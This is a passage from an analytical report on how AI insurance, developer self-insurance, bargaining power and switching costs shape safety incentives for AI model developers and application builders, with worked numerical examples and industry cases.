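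Specialist insurers have begun to sell the missing cover, and they look at safety. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products that cover some AI risks, with limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. According to Lloyd's, the London insurance market, Armilla insures both AI vendors and the businesses that use AI, and evaluates models independently. AIUC ties its policy to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard. The paper relies on insurers' public statements, so the policies themselves may cover less.

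Two of these products reward a vendor directly, because a vendor that passes the insurer's assessment can offer its customers a guarantee that a less reliable competitor can't. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that vendors give their customers about how well an AI system will perform. Armilla sells a product warranty that vendors use to stand out when selling to large companies.

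In the invented two-firm example, the integrator's checks cost €3 million and cut the expected loss by €5 million. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a flat premium, the integrator saves nothing by checking. If the insurer can verify the checks by inspection and lowers the premium by €5 million, the integrator again gains €2 million by checking. This works even for the start-up, which owned only €50 million and so had too little to lose from a claim to justify the checks.

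But the start-up wouldn't choose to buy that insurance. If the core vendor does no checks, a fair premium would be €15 million, and the start-up would pay €18 million with its own checks. Without insurance or checks, it has a 20% chance of losing its €50 million, an expected loss of only €10 million. Insurance would make it careful only if a customer or a law required it to have cover.

### Why the conditions fall on builders

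Trout and colleagues expect most buyers of AI insurance to be application builders and the businesses that use their products, so these firms pay the premiums and go through the audits. They also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80% of the market for models that businesses use over the internet. A defect in one model could lead thousands of insured firms to claim at once, and insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such combined losses.

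Under that exclusion, a builder could pass every audit and still have no insurance against a fault in a model it can't inspect. A claim against the developer would be capped at about a year's fees. The insurer would also need detailed logs to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in the builder's setup. So insurance supports the integrator view for faults in the builder's own work, but may widen the gap between the layers for faults in the model.

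AI developers have trouble getting enough insurance themselves. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. One source said the figure was much lower, and all the sources agreed that the coverage fell far short of the possible claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers", as Carrier Management (2025) reported, and OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money in its own insurance company.

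A developer that insures itself saves the full amount of every claim it prevents, and that amount can be large. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. This somewhat supports the core-vendor view, but only for claims that can be brought against the developer. The largest of these so far have been about copyright, and most of the harm from a builder's product never leads to a claim against the company that made the model.

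### Who can walk away

A firm can also demand safety work from its partner if the partner is the more dependent of the two. Carmakers have this power over many suppliers, which together make about 70% of a typical car but depend on the carmaker for their next order.

Google has no close competitor as a supplier to handset makers outside China. After American sanctions in 2019, Huawei could no longer put Google's apps on new phones, and its sales outside China collapsed, though later restrictions on its chips also contributed. A small maker therefore has to accept Google's security rules, but Samsung can bargain. A Google executive testified in a 2023 trial that the company had agreed to pay Samsung $8 billion over four years to keep Google's search engine, app store and assistant as defaults on its phones. Google's patch deadline is even harder to enforce against such a valuable partner,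 so bargaining power in this market comes largely from size.

AI has few large core vendors, as the 80% figure suggests, but customers move between them. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

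Even when a company uses several models, each can be hard to replace. The company may use one for programming and another for customer service, with instructions and tests written for each. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of respondents had switched to another developer in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same developer. Menlo found that builders switched mainly for better performance, so developers gain more customers by making models more capable than by making them safer, except where the same improvement makes a model both more accurate and safer.

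Whether easier switching would help safety depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that costs a builder €3,000 a year in higher fees and lost sales, and prevents €10,000 of expected harm. A builder that bears 20% of the harm saves €2,000, so it is €1,000 worse off and will move to a laxer developer if switching is cheap enough. A builder that bears half of the harm is €2,000 better off and would switch to get the safeguard. The safeguard benefits a builder only if it bears more than 30% of the harm. Easier switching helps builders act on these incentives, and many of them bear little of the harm.

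Tsoy's result that competition leaves developers' safety spending unchanged depends on it being costly for builders to switch developers. If builders could switch cheaply, a strict developer could lose the careless ones and keep the careful ones. Its own products would then look safer, while the careless builders kept working with other developers.

A stricter developer lost a large customer in February 2026, when the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department the same day, though it said its contract had similar limits. Meanwhile, Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. The dispute was about permitted uses and involved a very unusual customer, so it is weak evidence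 about ordinary builders. But it shows that a developer can lose business and gain public approval from the same decision.

A small builder may not need a model developer with laxer safety standards, since FoloToy's bear was soon back on sale, apparently still running on an OpenAI model.
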